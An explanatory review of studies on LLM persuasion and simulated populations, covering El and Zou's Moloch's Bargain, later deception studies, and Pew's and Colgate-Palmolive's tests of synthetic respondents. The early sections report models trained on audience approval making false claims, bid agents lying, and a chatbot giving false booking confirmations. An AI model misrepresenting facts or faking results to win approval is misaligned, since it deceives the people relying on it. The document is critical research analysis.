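In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether competition for customers, votes and likes has a similar effect. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

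In the sales task, a model read the Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read both pitches, wrote their thoughts and chose which product they would buy. The election task used biographies of congressional candidates, and the social media task used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In every task, the instructions required the model to stay faithful to its source.

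The simulated customers had short biographies from a collection of character profiles. The examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who wants to get back to her aunt and uncle in Kansas, and a washed-up actor from the film comedy *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from this audience. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that the majority preferred, along with the model's notes for writing it, and trains the model to produce more like it. Text feedback adds a task, which is to predict what each of the twenty customers thought. Its training error is

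L = −log p(w|a) − λ Σ log p(tᵢ|a, m₁, m₂),

where a is the product description, m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches, w is the winning pitch with its notes, and tᵢ is the written reaction of customer i. El and Zou set λ to 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term. The reactions can help because a choice reveals only which pitch won, while a comment may reveal that the customer liked the choice of colours.

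El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared each with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o then judged each message by answering fixed questions, called probes. The table gives the results for the probes that come closest to measuring false claims. A gain of 6 means the trained model won 56% of the choices.

| Task, model and method | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before (%) | Flagged after (%) | Change (points) | Reported change |
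|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen, rejection | +0.08 | 0.91 | 1.43 | +0.52 | +57.1% |
| Sales, Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91 | 1.27 | +0.36 | +39.6% |
| Sales, Llama, rejection | +6.26 | 2.28 | 2.41 | +0.13 | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28 | 2.60 | +0.32 | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection | +2.41 | 5.70 | 6.97 | +1.27 | +22.3% |
| Elections, Qwen, text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70 | 7.23 | +1.53 | +26.8% |
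| Elections, Llama, rejection | +4.16 | 5.08 | 6.41 | +1.33 | +26.2% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 | +1.33 | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, rejection | +5.44 | 1.66 | 3.97 | +2.31 | +139.2% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66 | 4.79 | +3.13 | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, rejection | +2.82 | 7.78 | 6.64 | −1.14 | −14.7% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78 | 5.53 | −2.25 | −28.9% |

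### How large the increases were

The relative changes make some small differences look large. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 to about 15 flagged pitches out of 1,024. If each of those 24 flagged pitches had been equally likely to come from either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. Qwen also gained almost no customers in that test, so the rise in misrepresentation came with hardly any commercial success.

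The social media result for Qwen is much stronger. With text feedback, flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, while the win rate rose by 7.5 points. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

The abstract combines some figures from different experiments. Its 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, or roughly one extra flagged pitch. In the election task, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The "increase in sales" is measured as a share of simulated choices between two pitches, not as the number of products sold.

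The probes use different definitions of falsehood for different tasks. For elections and social media, "disinformation" means any number or quantitative claim that the source does not contain. Read literally, that would include a harmless "five reasons to vote". The sales probe flags pitches that recommend, justify or play down unfair or deceptive conduct, which is a broader test than whether a claim contradicts the description. In El and Zou's clearest example, a pitch for a watch case promised soft silicone, a material that the description never mentioned. That pitch would be flagged under either test. When El and Zou checked the sales probe by hand, they agreed with it on 18 of 20 examples. Twenty examples are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred, which would matter when the probe flags only one or two pitches in a hundred.

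Two further probes tested for populist language and encouragement of dangerous acts. Populist language was already common in the election statements and became more common, rising from 26.7% to 30.0% for Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou treat it as a harm because it divides people and simplifies difficult issues, but a candidate can use populist language without saying anything false.

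### Different models, audiences and runs

El and Zou report that harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five probes. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both training methods even though its posts received more likes. Across both models and methods, the relative change on the social media disinformation probe averages a 71.1% rise. The average change in percentage points is only about +0.5, because Llama started from a much higher rate than Qwen.

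El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience. Instead of a biography, each simulated person had a randomly drawn age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home. This audience also chose the trained models more often, but the harms were less consistent. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language increased in every comparison. Use of invented numbers in election statements did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. When each training method is counted separately, the probes detected increases in 18 of 20 comparisons for the first audience and 13 of 20 for the second.

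El and Zou averaged their main results over three runs, but they repeated only the probe, not the training. The runs therefore measure how consistently GPT-4o answers the probe question, but not how much the results would change if they trained the models again.

The untrained models give a rough idea of the missing uncertainty. The probe flagged 7.78% of untrained Llama's social media posts in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second. The audience shouldn't have affected these rates, because it hadn't trained the model yet. They probably differ because the model wrote new posts for each experiment. This 1.9-point difference is larger than any of the sales or election changes in the table, so those increases may partly reflect which texts the models happened to write. Qwen's increase with text feedback on social media is more convincing, since it appeared with both audiences and was larger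 than 1.9 points each time.

Later work has also produced mixed results. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models bid for contracts from a client played by GPT-4o. After a bid, each model revised its own written instructions to improve its chances, with no change to its internal settings. When the rules allowed deception, one model from the Qwen family raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and made more false claims. But deception was common from the start, and even without permission to deceive, each of the six models made at least one false claim in 84% or more of the single-round sessions. GPT-4o also identified the false claims, although Ying and colleagues report that its judgements agreed well with human ones.

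*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides some evidence against a general link between commercial rewards and lying. Its customer-service agents handle disputes with simulated customers over matters such as refunds, deposits and insurance claims. Before each conversation, the agent answers a neutral question that tests whether it knows what the company owes the customer. If it does, a later denial is more likely to be a lie than a mistake, whereas El and Zou's probes cannot distinguish the two. Training for honesty reduced lying, but none of the rewards for serving the company's interests increased it by more than measurement noise. The tasks and rewards differ from El and Zou's, so this is not a direct replication.

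### Whether real people would reward the same behaviour

Williams and colleagues accept that most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority would, since a chatbot could still learn through training to identify and target them. That is plausible, but the simulated minority was unusually easy to learn from. Its members rated replies according to a stated rule, and those ratings were used directly in training. Real people rarely rate replies and do so for many reasons, as with the hearts on Meta AI, and companies combine such ratings with other signals. The experiment does not show whether a chatbot could still learn to single out 2% of users from such sparse, mixed feedback.

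The booking result depends less on how realistic the simulated users are. Almost anyone who believes a false confirmation will like it better than an error message, so the result requires only that users rate the conversation before they learn the confirmation was false.

Williams and colleagues also mention a 2023 press report about a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot from Chai. They thought the published screenshots resembled their own results and could reflect Chai's training for engagement. The resemblance is concerning, but it cannot establish what caused the chatbot's replies.

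El and Zou tested one of their trained models on real people. They showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to 38 participants, who chose the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. El and Zou somewhat overstate the statistical significance because they treat the choices as independent, although each participant made about 25. Still, the agreement suggests that the simulated customers' choices were a reasonable guide to which pitches people would prefer on average.

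The participants' preference is weak evidence that people would reward false claims. At the rate the probe measured for this model, only one or two of the 49 pitches would contain misrepresentation, so the preference must have come almost entirely from something else, perhaps a livelier style. The simulated results also give little sign that misrepresentation won customers, since training raised the win rate by 5.9 points but the share of flagged pitches by only 0.3. In these tests, misrepresentation looks like a side effect of learning to write persuasively.

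A more direct test would show people two pitches that differ only in one invented detail, such as the silicone, and compare their choices with those of the simulated customers. The choices could easily differ, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches, while real shoppers can read reviews, return the product and warn others. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications in this way. They also suspect that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style. Twenty personas played by one model may share that preference, so their majority vote may add little independent judgement.

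In less dangerous settings, researchers can measure the effects on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses how to detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

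El and Zou also respond to doubts about their simulated audience by suggesting that future buyers may be AI models too. If shopping assistants buy things for people, a seller's model would need to persuade another model, and a simulated customer would resemble the real one more closely. The resemblance would still depend on the assistant judging pitches much as GPT-4o-mini does when it plays Dorothy. An assistant that can search the web might look up what the watch case is made of before buying.

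## Survey respondents made by prompting an ordinary assistant: Pew's 2026 test

Readers take a synthetic poll's percentages as facts about a population, so the poll has to meet a stricter standard than a simulated customer comparing two sales pitches, who only has to prefer the one that real customers would. The cheapest way to make a synthetic poll is to give an ordinary assistant model a persona prompt and a questionnaire, with no further training. Pew Research Center, which surveys the US public on politics and society, reported a large test of this approach in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, released on 30 September 2026.

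Pew has a stake in the result of this test, since one of its commitments is that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys" (Claudia Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). But it published the results for many individual questions, so readers can check some of its conclusions and draw their own.

### How Pew built the twins

Pew made digital twins of members of its American Trends Panel, a group of randomly selected US adults who regularly answer its surveys. Each twin took the same survey as its human counterpart, with the questions in the same order and in the same language, English or Spanish. The model answered one question at a time, and each prompt included its earlier answers to help it stay consistent.

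The prompt also contained a detailed profile. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2026) lists nearly 50 standard items, including the person's income, how often they prayed, how strongly they were attached to a party and which candidate they chose in 2024. Pew added 71 items from a survey the same person had taken in 2025, on topics such as trust in other people, transgender athletes and cuts to Social Security.

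The last part of each profile was an "expert reflection". Pew had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, take the role of a social scientist and describe what the person's profile seemed to imply. In one reflection, it inferred that a young graduate who was online almost constantly probably saw a wide range of news sources. The reflections were meant to bring out patterns that a model might overlook in a list of raw answers. But a reflection contains no new evidence about the person, and it could encourage the model to answer from a stereotype.

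Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered as the twin. Pew used a low reasoning setting, which limits how much the model works through a question before answering. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.1 took one of the surveys with the same prompts.

Pew could have asked the model to estimate the percentages directly, and it acknowledges that research has generally found such estimates more accurate. It chose twins because their answers can be broken down by party, age or race and still add up to the overall result. Because the study tests twins rather than direct estimates, it may understate how well a model can estimate public opinion.

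### An average error of 12 points

The twins repeated three surveys with nearly 300 questions in all. Pew Research Center reports the average error for each:

| Human survey | Twins | Some of the topics | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 6,700 | The Trump administration, Venezuela, immigration officers, data centres | 11.3 |
| March 2026 | 3,398 | World affairs, knowledge of the US Constitution | 14.7 |
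| April 2026 | 4,981 | Presidential approval, Iran, sleep | 11.2 |

The gap averaged about 12 points across the three and exceeded 15 points on around 28% of the questions. Two polls of 5,000 randomly chosen people would usually differ by only about a point on each answer through chance. Pew also used the January survey to choose its set-up, which could have made that result look better than it should. The April result was almost the same, so this probably made little difference.

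Pew's measure is the average absolute error. Pew Research Center (2023) defined it in an earlier study of survey accuracy: take the error on each answer to a question, ignore whether it is too high or too low, and average these errors over the answers. With h for the human percentage, s for the synthetic one and k for the number of possible answers, the error on a question is

(1/k) Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|.

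One of the April questions asked how well the phrase "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump. Pew Research Center gives these results:

| Answer | Humans (%) | Twins (%) | Absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very well | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Fairly well | 22 | 48 | 26 |
| Not too well | 21 | 44 | 23 |
| Not at all well | 40 | 3 | 37 |

The errors across the four answers add up to 97 points, an average of about 24. Combining the two favourable answers gives 53% for the twins and 38% for the humans, an error of only 15 points. The combined figure does not show that almost none of the twins said "not at all well", the answer 40% of the humans gave.

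An average error of 24 points here means that nearly half of the twins, not a quarter, would have to change their answers for the shares to match the human ones. The measure divides by the number of possible answers, so the same average represents more twins when a question has more answers. An average error of 12 points means that 12 in every 100 twins would have to change their answers on a question with two answers, but 24 in every 100 on a question with four.

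The measure also doesn't reflect whether the twins got the majority right. In the January survey, 60% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases. The Opus twins put this at 62% and the GPT twins at 48%, so only Opus got the majority right. But across the four separate answers, from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases", the average error works out at 10.5 points for Opus and 10 for GPT. Assigning 25% to each answer would have produced a smaller error, about 8 points, while showing the country evenly split.

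### Republicans, Black adults and a fixed approval rating

The errors were larger within most groups than for the public as a whole. They averaged 16.1 points for Republicans and Republican leaners, 15.1 for Black adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 13.6 for Democrats and Democratic leaners. Pew also names people without a college education and those who rarely or never go online among the groups the twins represented worst. The human survey has more sampling error for smaller groups, which may explain some of the difference, but Republicans are far too numerous for it to explain much of theirs.

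Opposite errors in two groups can partly cancel out in the total. In April, Pew asked whether the United States was doing enough to prevent civilian casualties in its conflict with Iran. The twins' total was 10 points too high, but their figure was 9 points too low among Democrats and 29 points too high among Republicans. A client who buys a synthetic poll to compare the parties would therefore get less accurate results than the overall error suggests.

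Trump's approval rating shows the same weakness over time. Pew Research Center asked about it in two of the repeated surveys:

| Approve of Trump's performance | Humans, January (%) | Twins, January (%) | Humans, April (%) | Twins, April (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 46 | 34 | 46 |
| Democrats and leaners | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Republicans and leaners | 72 | 88 | 69 | 88 |

The twins matched Democrats closely but missed the decline among Republicans, so the overall figure stayed at 46%. Approval in Pew's human surveys had last been that high in February 2025, just after Trump returned to office.

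However, the Republican twins were sometimes less loyal to their party than real Republicans. Only 35% of them said it was acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces at work, compared with 67% of real Republicans. On other questions about current events, the twins overestimated concern about the cost of healthcare and greatly underestimated concern about electricity prices, so adjusting every answer in the same direction would not have corrected both errors.

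### Knowledge and opinions that people did not have

Pew's instructions told the twins that a realistic respondent might not know about some topics and might get facts wrong, but this had limited effect. Across all the opinion questions that offered "not sure" as an answer, humans chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%. So on an average question of this kind, at least 12 of every 100 respondents said they were not sure while their twins gave an opinion.

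The surveys also contained 13 factual questions. Humans answered about half correctly and twins about 80%. Some of the largest gaps concerned basic civics and foreign policy:

| Fact | Humans correct (%) | Twins correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 52 | 98 |
| NATO focuses on protecting its members' security | 56 | 99 |
| NATO's members are mostly in Europe and North America | 58 | 98 |
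| Greenland is a territory of Denmark | 63 | 82 |
| The Constitution does not protect the press from private companies | 33 | 30 |

These answers about the Constitution or NATO are correct, but many are fabricated when presented as a particular person's answers. On press freedom, at least 46% of people did not answer correctly but had a twin that did. A school system that used the twins to decide whether adults needed more civics teaching would conclude that almost none of them needed it.

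Unlike people, the twins also almost never gave wrong answers. When they didn't give the correct answer, they nearly always chose "not sure." They would therefore provide almost no examples of false beliefs for researchers who study misinformation, who are often more interested in a person who believes that Greenland belongs to Norway than in one who has no idea.

### Answers that no twin chose

In the human surveys, every answer to every question was chosen by at least one respondent. Among the twins, 47% of the questions had at least one answer that nobody chose, and 66% had at least one answer that fewer than 1% of respondents chose, compared with 1% of the questions in the human surveys.

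The answers the twins rarely or never gave were often at the ends of a scale. For example, 11% of Americans said that abortion should be illegal in all cases, but none of the Opus twins did. The twins also differed from people on nonpolitical questions. No twin reported sleeping four hours or less, compared with 5% of people, and 77% of the twins said they had trouble falling asleep on "some days", more than twice the human share.

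On several questions, the twins were close to unanimous:

| Group and view | Humans (%) | Twins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults: China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42 | 98 |
| All adults: China's influence has been getting stronger | 62 | 100 |
| Hispanic adults: at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 42 | 97 |
| Republicans and leaners: favourable view of Israel | 58 | 95 |
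| Democrats and leaners: billionaires are bad for the country | 45 | 86 |

Two different errors could produce figures like these. On trade with China, the model gave almost every twin the answer that was most common among humans. This resembles the earlier experiment in which a model could describe a 70/30 split but gave the majority answer on every call. The same error can't explain the World Cup figure, because the most common answer among Hispanic adults was "not at all likely", at 28%. There, the model exaggerated a stereotype that the majority did not fit. Making the twins' answers more varied could correct the first error and still leave the second.

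The comparison with GPT-5.1 shows how much the missing answers depend on the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports an average error of 13.3 points for GPT and 11.4 for Opus on the January survey. More strikingly, GPT tended to choose the ends of a scale, such as "extremely" or "not at all", while Opus tended to choose middle answers such as "somewhat". All of the GPT twins were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 69% of real adults and 70% of the Opus twins.

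The two models also simulated Republicans differently. In the human survey, 65% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 approved of him very strongly, compared with 88% in GPT's simulation and 46% in Opus's. Among real Republicans and Republican leaners, 74% had a favourable opinion of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In Opus's simulation 85% did, but in GPT's 63% had an unfavourable opinion. Anyone who commissioned a poll from only one of these models would not have known that the other gave different results.

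### What assistant training can and cannot explain

Pew did not vary how the models were trained, so its study cannot show that a particular training objective caused any of these errors. Some explanations still fit the pattern better than others.

The twins probably know too much for two reasons. A model learns the facts about NATO during next-word prediction, and assistant training then rewards correct and helpful answers, which may make it harder for the model to play someone who lacks that knowledge. The twins also gave few wrong answers, which fits this account. When they didn't know something they said so, as developers want an assistant to do, whereas many people guess or are confidently mistaken. The twins rarely answered "not sure" to opinion questions, as one might expect from a model that has learned to be useful to whoever asks.

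Assistant training is also a plausible reason for a model giving nearly everyone the same answer. But Opus and GPT are both assistants, so that training alone can't explain why the Opus twins clustered in the middle and the GPT twins moved to the ends. The models' developers may have rewarded different styles of answer, or the difference may come from something else in the training that neither company set out to control.

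Flattery does not explain much here. If the twins had a general tendency to please, they would have been consistently too favourable towards Trump, as simulated shoppers are towards products. They were too favourable about his promises, but only 9% thought that "a good role model" described him very or fairly well, compared with 26% of humans.

Old information more naturally explains the errors about current events. A model's training text ends at its knowledge cutoff date, and the conflict with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The profiles contained nothing about it either. A model in that position has to guess from party loyalty, which would explain why 93% of the Republican twins approved of the strikes, compared with 67% of real Republicans.

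The same explanation works less well for Trump's approval rating. A model with old information might have given the 84% approval among Republicans that Pew found when his term began, but the twins gave 88%. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) also lists Trump's approval and face coverings among the January questions on which at least one of the two models was within 5 points. Opus missed these by 9 and 21 points, so GPT-5.1, the earlier release, must have come close on both. GPT may have been right by luck, but its answers show that an earlier model did not have to repeat Trump's early popularity.

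Pew also checked more than 120 questions that it had asked in previous years. The twins' average error on these was again 12 points, which suggests that unfamiliar topics were not the main problem. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports separate experiments in which neither supplying simulated respondents with live news nor using newer models helped. Their results for the survey company Verasight did vary by topic, with errors of about 2 points on Trump's approval and up to 12.8 on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, since a larger sample reduces chance errors but cannot correct a mistake that the model repeats for every respondent.

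Some information was missing simply because Pew had not collected it. Nothing in a profile shows how long someone sleeps. Without that information, errors about individuals are unavoidable, but the totals don't have to be distorted. Pew's sleep results were also wrong at the group level, so the missing information can't be the whole cause.

Researchers could isolate the effects of assistant training by giving the same profiles to an open model before and after that training. A different approach, fine-tuning on real survey answers, changes the training objective.

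### The Stanford agents and the 85% figure

The digital twins that Stanford researchers built from interviews appear to have done much better, scoring 85% relative to people's own test-retest reliability. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, the twins gave the same answer as their subjects about 69% of the time. The subjects repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, and 69/81 is about 85%.

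*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a second project, Twin-2K-500, which built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins matched 72% of the held-back answers, or 88% after the same division. This implies that participants repeated about 82% of their own answers.

Dividing by test-retest reliability makes sense because even an excellent twin will appear to make mistakes if people misread a question or change their minds within two weeks. But the result can exceed 100%, so it isn't a percentage of a perfect copy. If someone answers "yes" to a question on 80% of occasions and "no" on the rest, two of her own answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Because a twin that always says "yes" leaves out this variation, it will agree with her 80% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 118%.

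The Stanford figure also concerns individuals, while Pew's 12 points concern groups, so neither can be converted into the other. If twins match 69% of people on a yes/no question, the group's percentages could be exactly right or off by as much as 31 points, depending on whether the mistakes cancel out. The group result does limit how high the individual match rate can be. On the question about Trump's promises, at most about half of Pew's twins could have matched the answer of the person they were modeled on.

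The Stanford agents had a clear advantage in their input, a two-hour interview in which people could explain their lives and views in their own words. Pew's twins had over a hundred profile items, many of them political, but those were answers to questions someone else had chosen. The questionnaires also differed, because Pew's included questions about wars and controversies only weeks old. The published results don't show how much of the difference in performance comes from the interviews.

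### A forecast of 14 Senate races

Tests on old surveys and elections have a further weakness, because the model's training data may include the results. For Verasight's November 2026 report, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns avoided this by making their forecasts five weeks before election day.

Morris and colleagues created 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. The mix of personas reflected the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They then compared the forecasts with the preliminary results and with polling averages from the same date.

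| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. Much of it came from an overall lean towards Republicans across the races. Without that lean, the errors would have been about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecast and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and the difference in winners was a single race.

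An 8.3-point error in the margin is also smaller than it looks next to Pew's figures, because a forecast that gives one candidate 4 points too many and the other 4 points too few gets the margin wrong by 8. The synthetic forecast was therefore much closer on votes than Pew's twins were on most attitudes. Voting is a favourable case because party identification predicts it so well, and Morris and colleagues call elections arguably the best case for the method.

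Morris and colleagues' personas usually got the direction of group differences right but understated their size, whereas Pew's twins often made the parties look further apart than they are. This may be because the answers were collected differently. Morris and colleagues used the model's probabilities, so a persona could count as 60% Democratic and 40% Republican. A Pew twin had to choose one answer, so a slight leaning was recorded as a firm position. Both approaches had trouble with people whose politics are hard to infer from a profile. In the Senate test, these were young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

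Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic polls do badly, although its researchers compared the forecasts with actual votes and also reported the polls' errors. Companies that sell simulations have the opposite interest and report much better results. In its marketing, StatSocial claims that its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* found an average error of 3.3 points against published benchmarks across more than 40 studies. It also compares its twins' 49.2% for Trump with the actual result of 49.9%.

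StatSocial's claim does not address Pew's findings question by question, and the two averages may both be accurate, because an average depends heavily on the questions and groups it covers. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes an earlier test in which the error was about 4 points on Trump's approval but averaged more than 10 within subgroups. A company that chose mostly familiar national questions could report a small error without having solved the problems Pew found. Similarly, a close match with an election result is good evidence only if the simulation was run before the result was known.

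Readers can make these allowances only if they know a figure is simulated. In March 2026, the news outlet Axios published a figure from Aaru, a company that uses AI to simulate populations, without labelling it as simulated.

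## Synthetic shoppers and over-favourable answers: the Colgate-Palmolive study

Pew's twins were too favourable to Donald Trump on some questions and too harsh on others. Errors that all go the same way are a greater risk for a firm that asks simulated shoppers about its own product. A model that overrates both candidates in an election poll, or both of two sales pitches, can still pick the right winner. But when a firm asks whether people would buy one new toothpaste, the same bias overstates demand, and the firm has little reason to question good news before it pays for a launch.

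Signed error keeps the direction of each miss, which Pew's absolute error ignores. If sᵢ is the simulated mean rating of product i and hᵢ is the human one, the signed error over n products is

(1/n) Σ (sᵢ − hᵢ).

Signed error works only for a quantity that runs from unfavourable to favourable, such as a mean rating or the share of people who would buy. It is useless for the shares of all the answers to one question taken together, because those errors always add up to zero.

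Suppose that a firm will launch any toothpaste with a mean rating of at least 3.5 out of 5, and that two simulated panels rate four flavours:

| Flavour | Real shoppers | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Cinnamon | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Ginger | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mint | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Absolute error | | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Signed error | | +0.4 | 0 |

Both panels have the same absolute error. If the firm followed Panel A, it would launch all four flavours, including the two that real shoppers rated below 3.5. But Panel A ranks the flavours correctly, and a firm that knew about the bias could subtract 0.4 from every rating. Panel B has no overall bias, yet a firm that followed it would choose charcoal over mint, and no single correction to the ratings would fix that. A buyer needs to know both the direction of a panel's errors and whether its ratings separate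 good products from bad ones.

### From a written answer to a rating

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues tested simulated shoppers on 57 surveys, each about one idea for a personal-care product. Each survey had 150 to 400 US participants, 9,300 in all, who rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. The paper attributes the surveys only to a leading corporation in that market, but two of the paper's authors work at Colgate-Palmolive. Most of the others work at PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy that has published software for the method.

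For each participant, a model received the person's recorded details, such as age and income, and the slide describing the product. The models were GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. Maier and colleagues compared three ways of getting a rating. In the first, the model gave a number directly. In the second, it wrote a short answer, which a second call to the same model turned into a number. The third, semantic similarity rating, also starts with a written answer but converts it to a number without relying on a language model's judgement.

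The conversion uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the shopper's answer with five reference statements, one for each rating, that range from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. Each comparison gives a cosine similarity γ, which is higher when the two lists point in more nearly the same direction. The probability of rating r is then

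p(r) = (γᵣ − γₘᵢₙ) / Σ (γₖ − γₘᵢₙ),

where γₘᵢₙ is the lowest of the five similarities and the sum runs over all five ratings. For an answer such as "I'd probably try it if it isn't too expensive", the calculation might look like this, with invented similarities:

| Rating | Similarity | After subtracting the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 11% |
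| 3 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 30% |

The subtraction matters because even opposite statements about buying something have fairly similar embeddings. Without it, the five probabilities here would all lie between 16% and 23%. Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of reference statements, averaged the results for each answer, and then averaged over all the shoppers.

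A realistic spread of ratings doesn't show that the simulated shoppers disagreed with one another. If a hundred of them all wrote the sentence in the example, the panel's ratings would still range from 2 to 5.

### What "90% of human reliability" measures

According to the abstract, the method achieves 90% of human test-retest reliability. This figure resembles the Stanford agents' 85%, but it concerns the ranking of products rather than individuals' answers, and nobody in the Colgate-Palmolive study took a survey twice.

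Maier and colleagues instead split each survey's participants into two random halves and calculated each half's mean rating. Across the 57 products, they measured the correlation between the two sets of means, which shows how well one group of people predicts another. They then measured the correlation between one human half and a simulated panel of the same size. After 2,000 random splits, they divided the average human-to-simulated correlation by the average human-to-human one.

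GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating reached 90% of the human ceiling. Its correlation was about 0.72, which implies a ceiling of roughly 0.8. The ceiling is that low because the products were hard to tell apart. Their mean ratings averaged 4.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 or 0.2 (the paper gives both figures), so chance differences between the two halves of the human sample could easily change the products' ranking.

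Adding the same amount to every rating does not change a correlation, so the score would still have been 90% if the simulated shoppers had rated every product a full point too high. The score is evidence that the panel can rank products, but not evidence about favourable bias.

### Lower ratings and a misleading panel

The table gives the results for shoppers who saw the product slide. Distribution similarity compares the shares of human and simulated respondents who gave each rating or a lower one. It equals 1 minus the largest gap between those shares, so 0.88 means the largest gap averaged 12 percentage points. The last column compares each mean with the human mean of 4.0.

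| Model and method | Share of attainable correlation | Distribution similarity | Mean rating | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct number | 81.7% | 0.26 | 2.96 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o, number from a second call | 84.7% | 0.72 | 3.67 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 90.2% | 0.88 | 3.77 | −0.2 |
| Gemini, direct number | 80.2% | 0.39 | 3.17 | −0.8 |
| Gemini, number from a second call | 92.1% | 0.59 | 3.33 | −0.7 |
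| Gemini, semantic similarity | 90.6% | 0.80 | 3.51 | −0.5 |
| Gemini, semantic similarity, no personal details | 15.5% | 0.91 | 3.94 | −0.1 |

When asked for a number, the models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people answered 4 or 5. When the models answered in writing instead, the distribution was much closer to the human one.

The simulated scores were lower than the human ones in every row, the opposite of what one would expect from a flattering panel. The gap was largest for the less attractive products. Maier and colleagues regard the lower scores as a possible advantage, because people in surveys tend to be too positive about products. That may be right, but the study contains no sales figures, so we can't tell whether the human 4.0 or the simulated 3.8 was closer to what people would have bought. Even a panel that is less favourable than a survey can overestimate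 sales.

The last row shows that simulated ratings can look human and still rank products poorly. When Maier and colleagues left out the shoppers' personal details, the ratings looked more human than in any other row, with a mean close to 4.0. But even with the best of the six sets of reference statements, the panel reached only 50% of the attainable correlation, compared with 92% when the shoppers had personal details.

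Both results arise because real shoppers gave nearly every product about a 4. A panel that gives every product the same favourable rating will therefore match their ratings well. A firm that checked only the distribution and the average would have approved the least useful panel in the table.

Maier and colleagues suggest that details about the shopper help a model to rank products because, without a detailed persona, models rate products more positively in general and make too little use of the product description. Income may be part of the explanation, since a person short of money has a reason to turn down an expensive mouthwash. Simulated shoppers with money problems gave lower ratings, as real ones did. The models reproduced differences by gender and region less well, so a close match on income does not justify trusting every demographic breakdown.

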